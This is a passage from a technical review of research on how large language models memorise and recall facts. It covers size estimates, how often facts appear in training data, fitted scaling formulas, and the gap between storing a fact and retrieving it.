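A good fit to open models also can't show which scoring rule is right. In the audit, the floored scores fitted those models better than the unfloored scores did, with an R² of 0.92 against 0.82, but GPT-5.5 is beyond the range where anyone can check the fit. Only two of the open models in the fit have more than 1 trillion parameters. One of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion, but its estimated size on the revised line is 2.2 trillion when it reasons before answering and 0.18 trillion when it does not.

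The estimates also depend on how often a model refuses to answer. The revised estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus falls from about 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 0.24 trillion in version 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals and treats the estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) gives models fragments of famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, instead of questions, and checks how often they predict the next word correctly. Practically every large training set includes these texts, so differences in exposure should matter less than they do for obscure facts. Nikolić combined the results for many texts and fragment lengths into one index, which rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of parameter count across 19 dense open models (R² of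 0.95).

The method infers only a lower bound on a model's size, which is safer than inferring a single number. The bound held for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models that Nikolić tested. This is good evidence that some form of memory can reveal a model's approximate size, although reciting a famous book is different from recalling a fact.

### Total and active parameters

Three of Li's findings held up in the audit. Recall rises log-linearly with model size, and the slope was about 15 points per tenfold increase in every subset of open models that Sturgeon and Chan tried. Newer models recall no more than older ones of the same size. In mixture-of-experts models, recall depends more on the total number of parameters than on the number active for each token.

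The last of these matches the storage experiments, in which mixture-of-experts models stored nearly as many facts as dense models of the same total size. Across 41 real mixture-of-experts models in the revised data, total parameters predict the score better (R² = 0.67) than active parameters do (R² = 0.41).

DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them for each token. A line fitted only to dense models gives 67% for a dense model with 671 billion parameters and 48% for one with 37 billion. DeepSeek V3 scored 69%, close to the figure for its total parameter count.

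Sturgeon and Chan agree with the finding but caution that the gap in R² exaggerates it. Most of these models have between 10 billion and 40 billion active parameters, and a quantity that varies so little cannot explain much variance, whatever its real effect. In the first version's data, estimates of a model's size from its score were typically off by a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active parameters, a much smaller difference than the gap in R² suggests. The comparison with dense models is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how widely active parameter counts vary.

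Mixture-of-experts models score about 2 to 4 points higher than dense models of the same total size, and they also tend to be larger, so fitting one line to both kinds makes it slightly too steep. Separate fits give slopes of 15.1 points for dense models and 14.5 for mixture-of-experts models, so doubling the size of either kind adds about 4.5 points, instead of the 4.8 given by the combined line.

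### How much of the line comes from the design

Li sorted the questions into tiers using models of increasing size, then weighted every tier equally. This would produce a nearly straight line almost regardless of how facts are distributed in the world.

Suppose every model could answer all the questions in the tiers up to its own size and none above them. The landmark with 0.5 billion parameters would then score one-seventh, or 14%, and Kimi K2.5, which defines tier 5, would score five-sevenths, or 71%. Kimi is about 2,000 times larger, or 3.3 tenfold increases, so the score would rise by about 17 points per tenfold increase in size. Li measured a rise of 15.9 points, and the two models actually scored 17% and 74%, close to what the sorting rule implies. If Li had chosen landmarks spaced further apart in size, the slope would have been lower.

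To check whether the fit depended on the landmarks, Li predicted each one from a line fitted without it, and R² barely changed. But this does not remove the problem, because all the other models were still answering questions that had been sorted using the landmarks.

The shape of the curve also depends on weighting the tiers equally. The world contains far more obscure facts than famous ones, so 200 questions about minor museums and hills represent far more facts than 200 questions about capitals and composers. If the score weighted each tier by the number of facts it represents, small models would score close to zero. Recall might then grow roughly in proportion to parameter count, as storage did in the experiments with invented facts, and the curve would bend sharply upward on a logarithmic scale.

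The slope of 15.9 points depends on which questions are asked and how they are scored. Within single tiers, the slope ranges from about 2 to 30 points. Keeping the old penalty for wrong answers and removing the floor gives an overall slope of 29.5. In the 2020 experiments with T5 models, a tenfold increase in size added about 12 points on TriviaQA but only about 4 on Natural Questions.

Almost none of the 93 models were used to sort the questions, so the test's design cannot explain why so many of the others fall close to the line. If recall depended mainly on a model's age, its developer or the quality of its training text, they would have scattered widely around the line even with the questions sorted this way. The close relationship between size and recall is a real finding, though the line's straightness and steepness depend considerably on the test's design.

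### Evidence from other tests

SimpleQA is a useful check because OpenAI chose its questions for difficulty, not to separate models of different sizes. Li collected developers' published SimpleQA scores for ten open models and found that the logarithm of parameter count predicted them with an R² of 0.90, compared with 0.99 for the same models on Li's own questions. This supports the link between size and recall. But ten models is a small sample, and developers seldom publish SimpleQA scores for small models, so the result doesn't show that recall rises linearly with the logarithm of parameter count across the whole range.

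Scores on tests that also require reasoning are less closely related to model size. For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the R² was 0.52 across 30 open models.

Jackson and colleagues also found that accuracy on AA-Omniscience rises clearly with parameter count among open models. But the hallucination rate does not consistently fall, so larger models are not reliably better at declining to answer questions they would get wrong.

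Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence from within model families in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked each model to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then automatically checked each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier against public databases. A model's score reflects how many of those details are real and belong together. The topics range from very broad to very narrow, so this test also covers a range of difficulty that was set without using any model's performance.

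Their main analysis covers 16 dense models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Within the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families, the score rose by 22 to 24 points out of 100 for each tenfold increase in size. Qwen 3 gained 37 points, which Smith and colleagues attribute partly to its smallest model scoring only about 5. Each family has only three to six models, so these slopes are rough. They also can't be compared directly with Li's, because a reference can be partly right and the models chose which references to give.

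Smith and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, which is nearly straight in the middle and flattens towards 0 and 100%. Any score with those limits must flatten eventually, so log-linear growth best describes the middle of the range.

*Beyond Questions* (2026) scores models on the share of their assertions that are correct and the share of the reference material they cover. Across ten open models, the combined score correlated at 0.85 with the logarithm of total parameter count (R² of about 0.72). It also rose with size within model families. Coverage was the main weakness. No model covered more than 35% of the material, while up to 83% of a model's assertions were correct.

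Llama 4 Scout scored lower here than a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters, about a ninth of Scout's size. It also fell below the line on Li's test, so its poor results probably reflect how Meta trained it and not a quirk of either set of questions.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) uses a harder test of 1,094 questions, each with more than one documented answer. A model gets full credit only if it gives all of them. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters got full credit on an average of 5.5% of questions, while the best model above 1 trillion got it on 52.4%. The gap is large, though comparing an average with a single best result overstates the effect of size.

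None of these tests used a ladder of models to sort its questions, and larger models recall more in all of them. Size still leaves considerable variation unexplained. In Smith and colleagues' study, parameter count and the number of publications on a topic together account for 60% of the variance across the 16 dense models, and for 74% to 94% within single families. Two models of the same size can therefore differ substantially if their developers trained them differently, and the same model can do well on one topic and badly on another that its training text rarely covered.

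## How the frequency of a fact in the training data affects its recall

Parameter count limits how much a model can store, while the training text largely determines which facts it learns. Models usually recall a fact easily if it appears in many training documents, but they often miss long-tail facts, which appear in only a few. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters released in 2022, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when about 10 of its training documents were relevant to the question, and more than 55% when about 10,000 were.

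### Counting relevant documents

That result comes from Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They used software that recognizes people, places and things under their various names, because writers phrase a fact in many ways and searching for one particular sentence would miss most statements of it. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processors.

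The count of relevant documents is approximate. Kandpal and colleagues read one document counted as relevant for each of 300 trivia questions. Only 33% of these documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some of it. So of ten documents counted as relevant, probably only three or four state the fact.

Accuracy rose with the number of training documents relevant to the question in every model tested, on both TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Larger models were also more accurate at the same document count. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, which has 560 million parameters.

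Rare facts are harder for models to recall from memory, but questions about them are probably no harder in themselves. People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data. GPT-Neo, another family of open models, showed the same pattern when the prompt included the right Wikipedia paragraph.

Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether the relevant documents cause the recall. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web pages. They took 100 trivia questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model from scratch on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but only slightly worse on those that had few, most of which the first model had already got wrong.

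The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model trained for fewer steps and was slightly worse in general. Kandpal and colleagues tried to account for this by examining only the questions whose documents they had deleted, but this does not separate the effect of losing those documents from the general decline. However, a slight general decline is unlikely to explain such a large drop, so the experiment is good evidence of a causal link. It does not show how much recall would change if a fact became ten times more common, because it compares having all the relevant documents with having none.

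Adding more text of the same kind improves recall only slowly. BLOOM gained about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents, so five times as much text would add about 7 points. Mixing in other sources may not help much either, because facts that are rare in one collection tend to be rare in others. Across five collections, including Wikipedia and several web crawls, rank correlations between document counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97.

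Larger models recall more rare facts, but this also takes large increases in size. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy grew log-linearly with parameter count (R² of 0.98). Extrapolating this trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people who could read the text, though their introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example. Neither number is a reliable forecast, because even the smaller one is over 5,000 times the size of the largest model they tested, and the trend comes from one model family trained in one way.

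*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2, a family of models whose full training text is public, with multiple-choice questions about entities that appear in that text exactly once. The models answered 54% of these questions correctly. On questions about events after the models' release, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 33% to 34% and the 32-billion-parameter model about 44%. The models therefore seem to retain some usable information from a single exposure. But Ye and colleagues had removed the later-event questions that any of the models could answer without seeing the options, which lowers those scores. Picking an answer from a list is also easier than recalling it.

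### Mentions of a fact and fame of its subject

A model may not know a particular fact about a subject even if the subject appears often in its training data. Kandpal and colleagues also counted documents that mention only the question's subject, or only its answer. Both counts correlated with accuracy overall, but neither predicted accuracy among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. A model could therefore be trained on thousands of documents about Dante without learning where he was born, if hardly any of them mentioned Florence.

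Li found a similar pattern in the questions about institutions and places. The table sorts these entities by how many Wikipedia language editions cover them and shows how often models could give an entity's name and its founding year.

| Language editions | Name correct | Year correct | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 30% | 26% | 4 |
| 6–15 | 61% | 53% | 8 |
| 16 or more | 73% | 47% | 26 |

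Li's explanation is that text about a famous bridge nearly always gives its name but rarely its opening year, so models see the name much more often as fame increases, but the year only slightly more often. This would explain why the gap widens, but not why models knew fewer years for the most famous group than for the middle one. The most famous group has only 39 questions, and the groups may contain different kinds of entity.

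Recall also depends on the kind of fact. Models recalled the founding years of academic journals about 20 points more often than the journals' fame would predict, and those of towns and other places about 31 points less often. Li suggests this is because bibliographies constantly repeat information about journals, while a town's founding date may appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia page.

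Fame also only partly predicted which of 345 computer scientists the models recognized. On average, 7% of models recognized a researcher with fewer than 100 citations, and 59% recognized one with at least 10,000. Citations and a related measure of research impact together explained only about 35% of the variation in recognition. Models recognized specialists in programming languages 44% of the time and specialists in computer architecture 18% of the time, even though the architecture specialists had slightly more citations on average. Li attributes such differences to tutorials, course materials and blog posts, which repeat some researchers' names far more than others.

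Li did not count mentions in any training text, so this explanation is an inference from which facts the models recalled. The citation data also wrongly credited some researchers with the work of others who shared their names. Kandpal and colleagues' document counts are more direct evidence that mentions of the specific fact matter.

Shared names can also make a fact harder to learn. After controlling for citations, Li found that models recognized 23% of researchers with common East Asian surnames, compared with 45% of those with uniquely spelled names. When several people share a name in the training text, a model learns a weaker link between that name and any one person's work.

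Jiang and colleagues built a formula around this idea of specificity. They searched the training text of 24 models, ranging from 14 million to 176 billion parameters, for the subject and object of each fact. If P(s) is the share of documents that mention the subject, P(o) the share that mention the object and P(s,o) the share that mention both, they compute

$$I = P(s,o)\,\log_2\frac{P(s,o)}{P(s)\,P(o)}$$

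The first factor is larger for facts that appear often, and the logarithm is larger for pairs that appear together more often than chance would predict, given how common each is alone. Jiang and colleagues then take the logarithm of I, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and call the score MI. They raise MI to the power 1 + 1/log₂ N, so that larger models get slightly higher values, and call the result size-dependent mutual information.

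Their examples show why specificity could matter. Csepel SC, a Hungarian sports club, appears in only 398 passages, but 172 of them (43%) also mention Budapest. Models correctly placed its headquarters there 66% of the time. Ohio and Columbus appear together in 1.2 million passages, but those are only 10% of the passages that mention Ohio, and accuracy on the state's capital was 19%. The 4% accuracy on "Paris is located in" is less convincing evidence, because the expected completion was "Europe" and "France" is also correct.

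Adding specificity improved the predictions. For Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, R² for averages over groups of similar facts rose from 0.60 using only the number of shared documents to 0.85 using MI. For single facts, the typical error fell only from about 30 percentage points to 27, so the formula is much better at predicting how well a model recalls a class of facts than whether it recalls a particular one.

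The size term raised R² by at most 0.005. Jiang and colleagues fitted each model separately, so size was constant within each fit. The exponent also falls only from 1.04 at 14 million parameters to 1.03 at 176 billion. The study is therefore good evidence about frequency and specificity, but it does not show how they combine with size.

Even for facts with the highest scores, four of the larger models answered only 53% to 63% of questions correctly. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that pre-training has an inherent limit on recall. But they averaged accuracy over 20 wordings, some of them odd. On birthplaces, for example, one of their models scored 19% with "[name]'s birth took place in" and 26% with "[name] was born in". Large recent models also answer nearly all the questions in Li's two easiest tiers correctly, so the models and the wording probably explain much of the low accuracy.

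### One formula for size and frequency

Smith and colleagues did combine the two, using 8,913 references that 38 models produced on 24 topics. References scored lower if any of their details were contradicted, and off-topic references lost some or all of their credit. Four people checked 288 of the references and found no fabricated ones that the automatic checker had marked as real. One of the paper's authors co-founded the company behind the checker, so the reported accuracy figures exclude that author's ratings.

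Smith and colleagues had no access to any of the models' training text, so they estimated each topic's frequency from the number of scholarly works about it in OpenAlex, a public index of research. The counts ranged from 32 works on preventing school dropout in rural areas to 8.6 million on energy. In 37 of the 38 models, quality tended to be higher on topics with more works.

For the 16 dense models, the best fit was

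$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here P is the parameter count, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is a sigmoid that keeps the result between 0 and 100%. The paper gives no unit for P, but the formula only makes sense with P in billions, because using the full count would give every model a score of almost 100%.

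For a topic with 1,000 works and a model with 8 billion parameters, the expression in brackets is 1.34 + 1.38 − 5.19 = −2.47, and its sigmoid is 8%. The table gives the results for other combinations.

| Works on the topic | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 18% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 25% | 51% |
| 100,000 | 17% | 46% | 72% |
| 1,000,000 | 25% | 57% | 81% |

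A tenfold increase in model size adds 1.48 to the expression in brackets, while a tenfold increase in the number of works on a topic adds 0.46. A model therefore matches one ten times its size when its topic has roughly 1,650 times as many works (10^(1.48/0.46)). For example, the formula gives 27% both for a model with 80 billion parameters on a topic with 1,000 works and for one with 8 billion on a topic with 1.65 million.

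This does not mean that a model needs 1,650 times as many exposures to a fact, because S counts works on a topic, and most new works add new facts instead of repeating old ones. S also affects how many correct answers exist. A model asked for ten references on a topic with 32 works has very few to choose from, however well it learned them.

Model size alone explains 42% of the variance in the scores, and topic frequency explains another 18 percentage points. Much of the remaining 40% comes from differences in training. For a topic with 38,000 works, typical of the study, the formula predicts a score of 15% for a model with 8 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 32% across all 24 topics, and Qwen3 8B averaged 5%. The formula therefore describes the average effect of size and frequency, and can be very inaccurate for a particular model.

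The formula is even less reliable when extrapolated. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 90% on climate change but 43% on preventing school dropout in rural areas. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 90% on the second topic would take about 50 trillion parameters. Their published coefficients give about 33 trillion, or at most about 35 trillion after allowing for rounding. Changing only the coefficient for model size by its stated error of 0.09 gives estimates from 18 trillion to 66 trillion. The two topics are also an extreme example, because the model's scores across all 24 topics had almost no correlation with the number of works on each topic.

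### Signal and interference

Smith and colleagues explain the formula with an idea called superposition. A network represents each concept as a direction in a space with a limited number of dimensions. When there are more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap, so retrieving one concept also picks up a little of many others. Two random directions in a space of n dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√n, which is 1% for 10,000 dimensions and 0.1% for a million.

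On this account, a model recalls a fact when the fact's signal is stronger than the interference from other facts. A rare fact can become recallable if it appears more often in the training data, which strengthens its signal, or if the network is larger, which reduces the interference.

To get a formula from this, Smith and colleagues assume that the frequency of the k-th most common fact is proportional to k^(−a), and that a fact's signal is its frequency raised to a power b. They also assume that the number of usable dimensions is proportional to P^g, which makes the interference proportional to P^(−g/2). The model can then recall facts down to a rank k* at which signal and interference are equal:

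$$k^{*} \propto P^{\,g/(2ab)}$$

A similar step gives a power of S, by assuming that frequencies within a topic rise as a power of S. Multiplying this by the power of P and taking logarithms gives a sum of log P and log S, as in the fitted formula. The sigmoid does not follow from the theory, and Smith and colleagues added it to keep the scores within their limits.

The fit gives only the combined effect of the assumed powers, so it cannot test them separately. Smith and colleagues estimated a at 1.23 from the frequencies of 65,026 scholarly concepts. If b and g are both 1, the number of recallable facts grows as P^0.41, so a tenfold larger model recalls only 2.6 times as many facts, whereas storage grew tenfold in the experiments with invented facts. Setting b to about 0.41 would make the growth linear, but the study does not measure b. The account is a plausible explanation of why size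 and frequency can substitute for each other, but the evidence mainly supports the formula as a description.

### From invented references to obscure ones

The fitted curve has three regions, and models make different errors in each. On the floor, they mostly produce templates filled with common names. Smith and colleagues could confirm only 22 of the 215 references that Llama 3.2 1B gave. For political science, the model gave nine references, and eight were Robert Dahl's book *Polyarchy* with different years. Qwen3 8B gave 236 references with only 62 first-author surnames, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

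In the range where reference quality rises steadily with model size, models often cite a real paper but get some details wrong. Among Llama 3.1 models, the share of references that passed every check rose from 30% at 8 billion parameters to 63% at 70 billion and 72% at 405 billion. The share that the checker could not verify at all fell from 42% to 18% and then 13%.

Gains become smaller near the ceiling because most references are already correct. The closed models Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 scored between 76% and 81%, but this was not a fixed limit, since DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 85%.

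Larger models also recalled more obscure papers. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B referenced correctly had a median of 2,419 citations. The median was 806 for Llama 3.1 405B and 589 for a version of it that another developer had trained further. Across ten dense models, the median fell by about 55% with each tenfold increase in size. *LLM-Metrics* (2026) cites separate work by Niimi that also links citation counts to the accuracy of generated references.

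Smith and colleagues could not find a citation count for about 10% of the correct references, and those were disproportionately obscure. The true difference between small and large models is therefore probably larger than measured. One would expect this pattern if models learn frequent facts first and larger models learn more of the rare ones.

### Why linear storage produces slow gains in accuracy

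The amount a model can store grows in proportion to its parameter count, but a model ten times larger scores only modestly higher on most tests. Zipf's law can explain both. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) states that, under this law, the frequency of the k-th most common word in a text is roughly proportional to k^(−α), with α close to 1. The second most common word therefore appears about half as often as the first, and the thousandth about a thousandth as often.

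Suppose that 10 billion facts follow the same law with α equal to 1, and that a model stores the most frequent ones first. If storage is linear in model size, a model ten times larger stores ten times as many facts. The table compares scores on two tests, one that picks questions in proportion to how often text mentions each fact and one that picks evenly from all facts.

| Facts stored | Questions picked by mentions | Questions picked evenly |
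|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 61% | 0.01% |
| 10 million | 71% | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 80% | 1% |
| 1 billion | 90% | 10% |

The k most common facts account for roughly ln k / ln M of all mentions, where M is the total number of facts. Each tenfold increase in k therefore adds about 10 points in the first test, although going from 100 million to 1 billion facts takes 100 times as many additional facts as going from 1 million to 10 million.

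Real tests fall between these extremes. Most TriviaQA questions concern facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents in GPT-Neo's training text, so they favor well-known facts. Li's test gives equal weight to seven levels of obscurity, which also produces log-linear growth. Li attributes that growth to Zipf's law, reasoning that the number of facts above a frequency cutoff grows logarithmically as the cutoff falls. This is wrong because under Zipf's law that number grows as a power of the cutoff. The share of mentions above the cutoff does grow logarithmically, as does the share of questions if they are spread evenly across levels of frequency.

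If α is slightly above 1, the most common facts account for a larger share of the mentions, and the gains shrink with each step. The share of mentions that belong to facts the model has not learned then falls by a roughly constant factor each time, much as loss does in scaling laws. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that scaling laws arise this way. As *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) summarizes their theory, language models learn tasks in descending order of frequency, and the frequencies follow a power law.

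*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) tests the effect of frequency by training models on artificial data. Loss fell smoothly as models grew when the frequencies of facts followed a power law, but when every fact was equally common, loss stayed nearly flat until models reached a critical size, then dropped sharply. The paper also proves, for an idealized model of limited capacity, that facts below a certain frequency are not worth storing, even if they appear many times in training.

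In real models, the cutoff is gradual. BLOOM correctly answered a quarter of the questions with about 10 relevant documents in its training data and less than 60% of those with about 10,000. Recall still grows roughly log-linearly if the cutoff moves toward rarer facts at a steady rate as models grow.

### Junk data and source tags

The number of exposures a model needs to learn a fact also depends on the rest of the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by mixing their invented biographies with junk. One-eighth of the training text described people whose facts each appeared 100 times. The other seven-eighths described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared or appeared only once. Both kinds of biography looked the same, so nothing in the text showed which people would appear again.

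The junk data cut the models' capacity for the useful facts by a factor of 20, from about 1 bit per parameter to about 0.05. More exposures to each useful fact raised capacity, but slowly. After 300 exposures, it was still 3 times lower than after 100 exposures without junk data, and after 1,000 exposures it was 1.3 times lower.

When the junk that made up the other seven-eighths of the text repeatedly covered only 1,000 people, the models stored as many useful facts as they did without it. The damage from junk therefore came from its huge number of rarely repeated facts, and not simply from the useful facts' smaller share of the text.

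Allen-Zhu and Li then added a special token to the start of every useful biography, as a stand-in for a source label such as "wikipedia.org". With 100 exposures, this reduced the loss of capacity from 20-fold to 2-fold. With 300 exposures, the models stored as much as they had after 100 exposures without junk. The training data didn't explain the token, but it always came before facts that recurred, so training could favor those facts.

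Real web pages usually differ from encyclopedia articles in style and subject, which may already give models some of the information that the token supplied, so the 20-fold loss is probably an extreme case. The experiment still shows that two models of the same size trained on a fact equally often can differ greatly in whether they learn it. This may be one reason model families with similar parameter counts score so differently on the same questions.

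## Why models fail to recall facts they have stored

A model can get a factual question wrong because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but couldn't retrieve it from the question. Recall tests usually don't distinguish these failures, but they have different remedies. Fixing a missing fact requires a larger model or more exposure to the fact in training, while a stored one may need only different training or more computation before the answer. In a Google study of Wikipedia facts, the strongest models had apparently stored 95–98% of them but failed to recall 26–34% when they had to answer immediately.

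### A fact learned but not retrieved

In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) deliberately produced this failure by training small models on invented capitals. They first trained one model on facts in five forms, including "Capital of A: B" and a question with its answer, and another on the same facts written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B". They then trained both models identically on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements.

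Both models completed "The capital of X is" correctly for more than 99% of the new facts tested. The researchers then tested them on the list entry "- Capital of X:", a form that neither model had seen in training. The five-form model gave the right capital 97.7% of the time, while the statement-only model never did.

The second model's accuracy on the list form stayed at zero even after four times as much training on the statements. But when Jang and colleagues replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state that the statement form produced, its accuracy rose to 96.3%. The model had therefore stored the facts in its weights but failed to retrieve them when given the list form. Earlier practice with the wrong capitals also raised accuracy on the list form to 64%, which means that much of what the models learned from practice was how to retrieve facts rather than the facts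 themselves.

The main experiments used a model with only 410 million parameters. Large commercial models are trained on facts and questions in many forms, so a change of punctuation is unlikely to make them fail this completely.

### Testing for storage in large models

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for the same gap in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They took 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages and used another model to write ten tasks for each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money.

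| Number of tasks | What the model receives | What the tasks test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The Wikipedia text up to the answer, either to complete or followed by a question | Storage |
| 2 | A question about the bassist's name, in two phrasings | Direct recall |
| 2 | A question about the band's name, in two phrasings | Reversed recall |
| 4 | The same four questions with four options each | Recognition |

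Each model answered every task eight times and passed a task if more than half of its gradable answers were correct. A fact counted as "encoded", or stored, if the model passed either of the tasks with the Wikipedia text, and as known only if the model passed all four questions without options. The storage tasks did not allow thinking (generating intermediate text before the answer), because the model might then work out a fact it had not stored.

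Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without thinking, Gemini failed to recall 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed on 34%. With thinking, those figures fell to 11% and 12%.

Some of this gap comes from the scoring rules, because a fact counts as stored if the model passes one of two questions, but as recalled only if it passes all four. Of the facts GPT-5 had stored, it passed both direct questions for 83% and both reversed questions for 74%, but all four for only about 65%. If only the direct questions count, it failed to recall 17% of its stored facts instead of about 35%. Most recall tests ask about a fact in one direction, so 17% is a better guide to how much stored knowledge they miss.

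The table shows how storage and recall change with size in Google's Gemma 3 models. The last column is the number of facts recalled directly divided by the number encoded.

| Parameters | Encoded | Encoded and recalled directly | Share of encoded facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 14% | 1% | 6% |
| 4 billion | 43% | 10% | 24% |
| 12 billion | 64% | 24% | 37% |
| 27 billion | 76% | 36% | 47% |

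Larger Gemma models stored more facts and could also recall a much larger share of the facts they stored, as the last column shows. Calderon and colleagues conclude that scaling improves storage but does not necessarily improve access to what is stored, noting that facts encoded but not directly recalled grew to 40% of the total. But this share can grow even while retrieval improves, because a small model has few encoded facts to miss.

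### Rare facts and reversed questions

Models often miss long-tail facts, sometimes even when those facts are stored in their weights. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages they studied with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, but directly recalled 85% of the encoded popular facts and only 63% of the encoded rare ones. Within this range of page popularity, rarity mainly hindered retrieval in the strongest models, but it also substantially hindered storage in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model.

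Models are also worse at recalling a fact in the reverse of the direction they learned it, which researchers call the reversal curse. Twelve of the 13 models tested did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones. When the questions were multiple choice with four options, however, nine models did better on the reversed questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models store the link in both directions and fail only at retrieving it.

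A model can also answer a multiple-choice question correctly without having stored the reverse link. Once "Love and Money" appears among the options, the model can start from the band and check whether Bobby Paterson was its bassist, which is the direction it learned. Lu and colleagues' models seemed to store the two directions of a fact separately, so some failures on reversed questions may be failures of storage rather than recall.

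### How thinking helps

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. It recovered only 5–15% of the facts they had not encoded, although the paper also gives the upper figure as 20%. The strongest models have few unencoded facts to test, only about 40 for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 mini provides a larger sample because it had not encoded about 17% of the facts. In that model, thinking recovered 52% of the encoded but unrecalled facts and 19% of the unencoded ones.

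Thinking helped most where recall without it was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones.

Thinking can help models answer even questions that need no chain of reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons for this in experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose thinking they could switch on and off. In one, they replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified still rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the extra computation was useful even though the repeated sentence contained no information about the question. The benefit stopped growing at around 2,000 tokens and then declined.

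The other reason is that related facts help a model recall the one it needs. Gekhman and colleagues listed the facts the model had mentioned while thinking and removed any statement that gave away the model's answer or the correct one. They then gave the model the list with thinking switched off. Thinking had raised the chance that at least one of several attempts would be correct, and the list produced most of the same improvement. The related facts probably work much like the Wikipedia text in the storage test, by making the prompt resemble the text the model learned the fact from. They can also mislead the model when they are false, since a model that invented facts while thinking was more likely to give a wrong final answer.

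These benefits may depend on training. Models trained to think gave correct answers more consistently when they did so. Gemma 3 models that were merely told to reason step by step were more likely to get at least one of eight answers right, but less likely to get most of them right. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that even models trained to reason can recall facts better when explicitly told to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics. It also reports that further training can improve this kind of reasoning.

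### Storage or guesswork

Completing a passage is good evidence of storage only if the passage does not give the answer away. The text in Google's test had a median length of 100 words, and that much text can narrow the possible answers considerably. The researchers tried to exclude guessable answers, such as "South Africa" after a sentence placing an airline's base in Johannesburg. The smallest Gemma model encoded only 14% of the facts, so the passages seldom revealed the answer to a model that knew little. But a larger model can combine the same clues with much more background knowledge. A stricter check would use passages about events after a model's training, which the model could complete correctly only by guessing or inference.

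In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested for guesswork with a much smaller clue. When one of 16 open models answered a question wrongly, they gave it the first token of the correct answer and let it continue. They left out one-token answers, since the clue would have been the whole answer. In all but the three least accurate models, the clue corrected between 40% and 50% of the errors, and this held for the models with 70 billion and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made fewer errors, but the clue corrected about the same share of them.

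The first token can also help with guessing. Someone who knows only that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" might guess Paris. To separate guessing from memory, the researchers tested four models on questions where the correct first token was not among the model's own likely choices. They gave each model both the correct token and a wrong one, matched for the type of answer and the probability the model had assigned to it. The models continued the correct start more confidently than the wrong one in 60–67% of cases, against 50% expected by chance. This shows some memory of the answer, but the margin is small enough that guesswork could explain many of the corrections on these questions.

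Some evidence that models store facts they fail to recall comes from tests that give them no clue. *Inside-Out* (2025) compares two ways of ranking correct answers above wrong ones, one using a model's internal activity and the other using its outputs. Across three models, measured knowledge was on average 40% higher in relative terms when the ranking used internal activity.

In the Google study, the passage test gives a rough upper estimate of the share of facts a model has stored, and the share it can recall with or without thinking gives a rough lower estimate. For GPT-5, these estimates are 95% and 84%. It recalled only 62% directly, so there is a substantial gap between storage and direct recall even if some of the completed passages were guesses.

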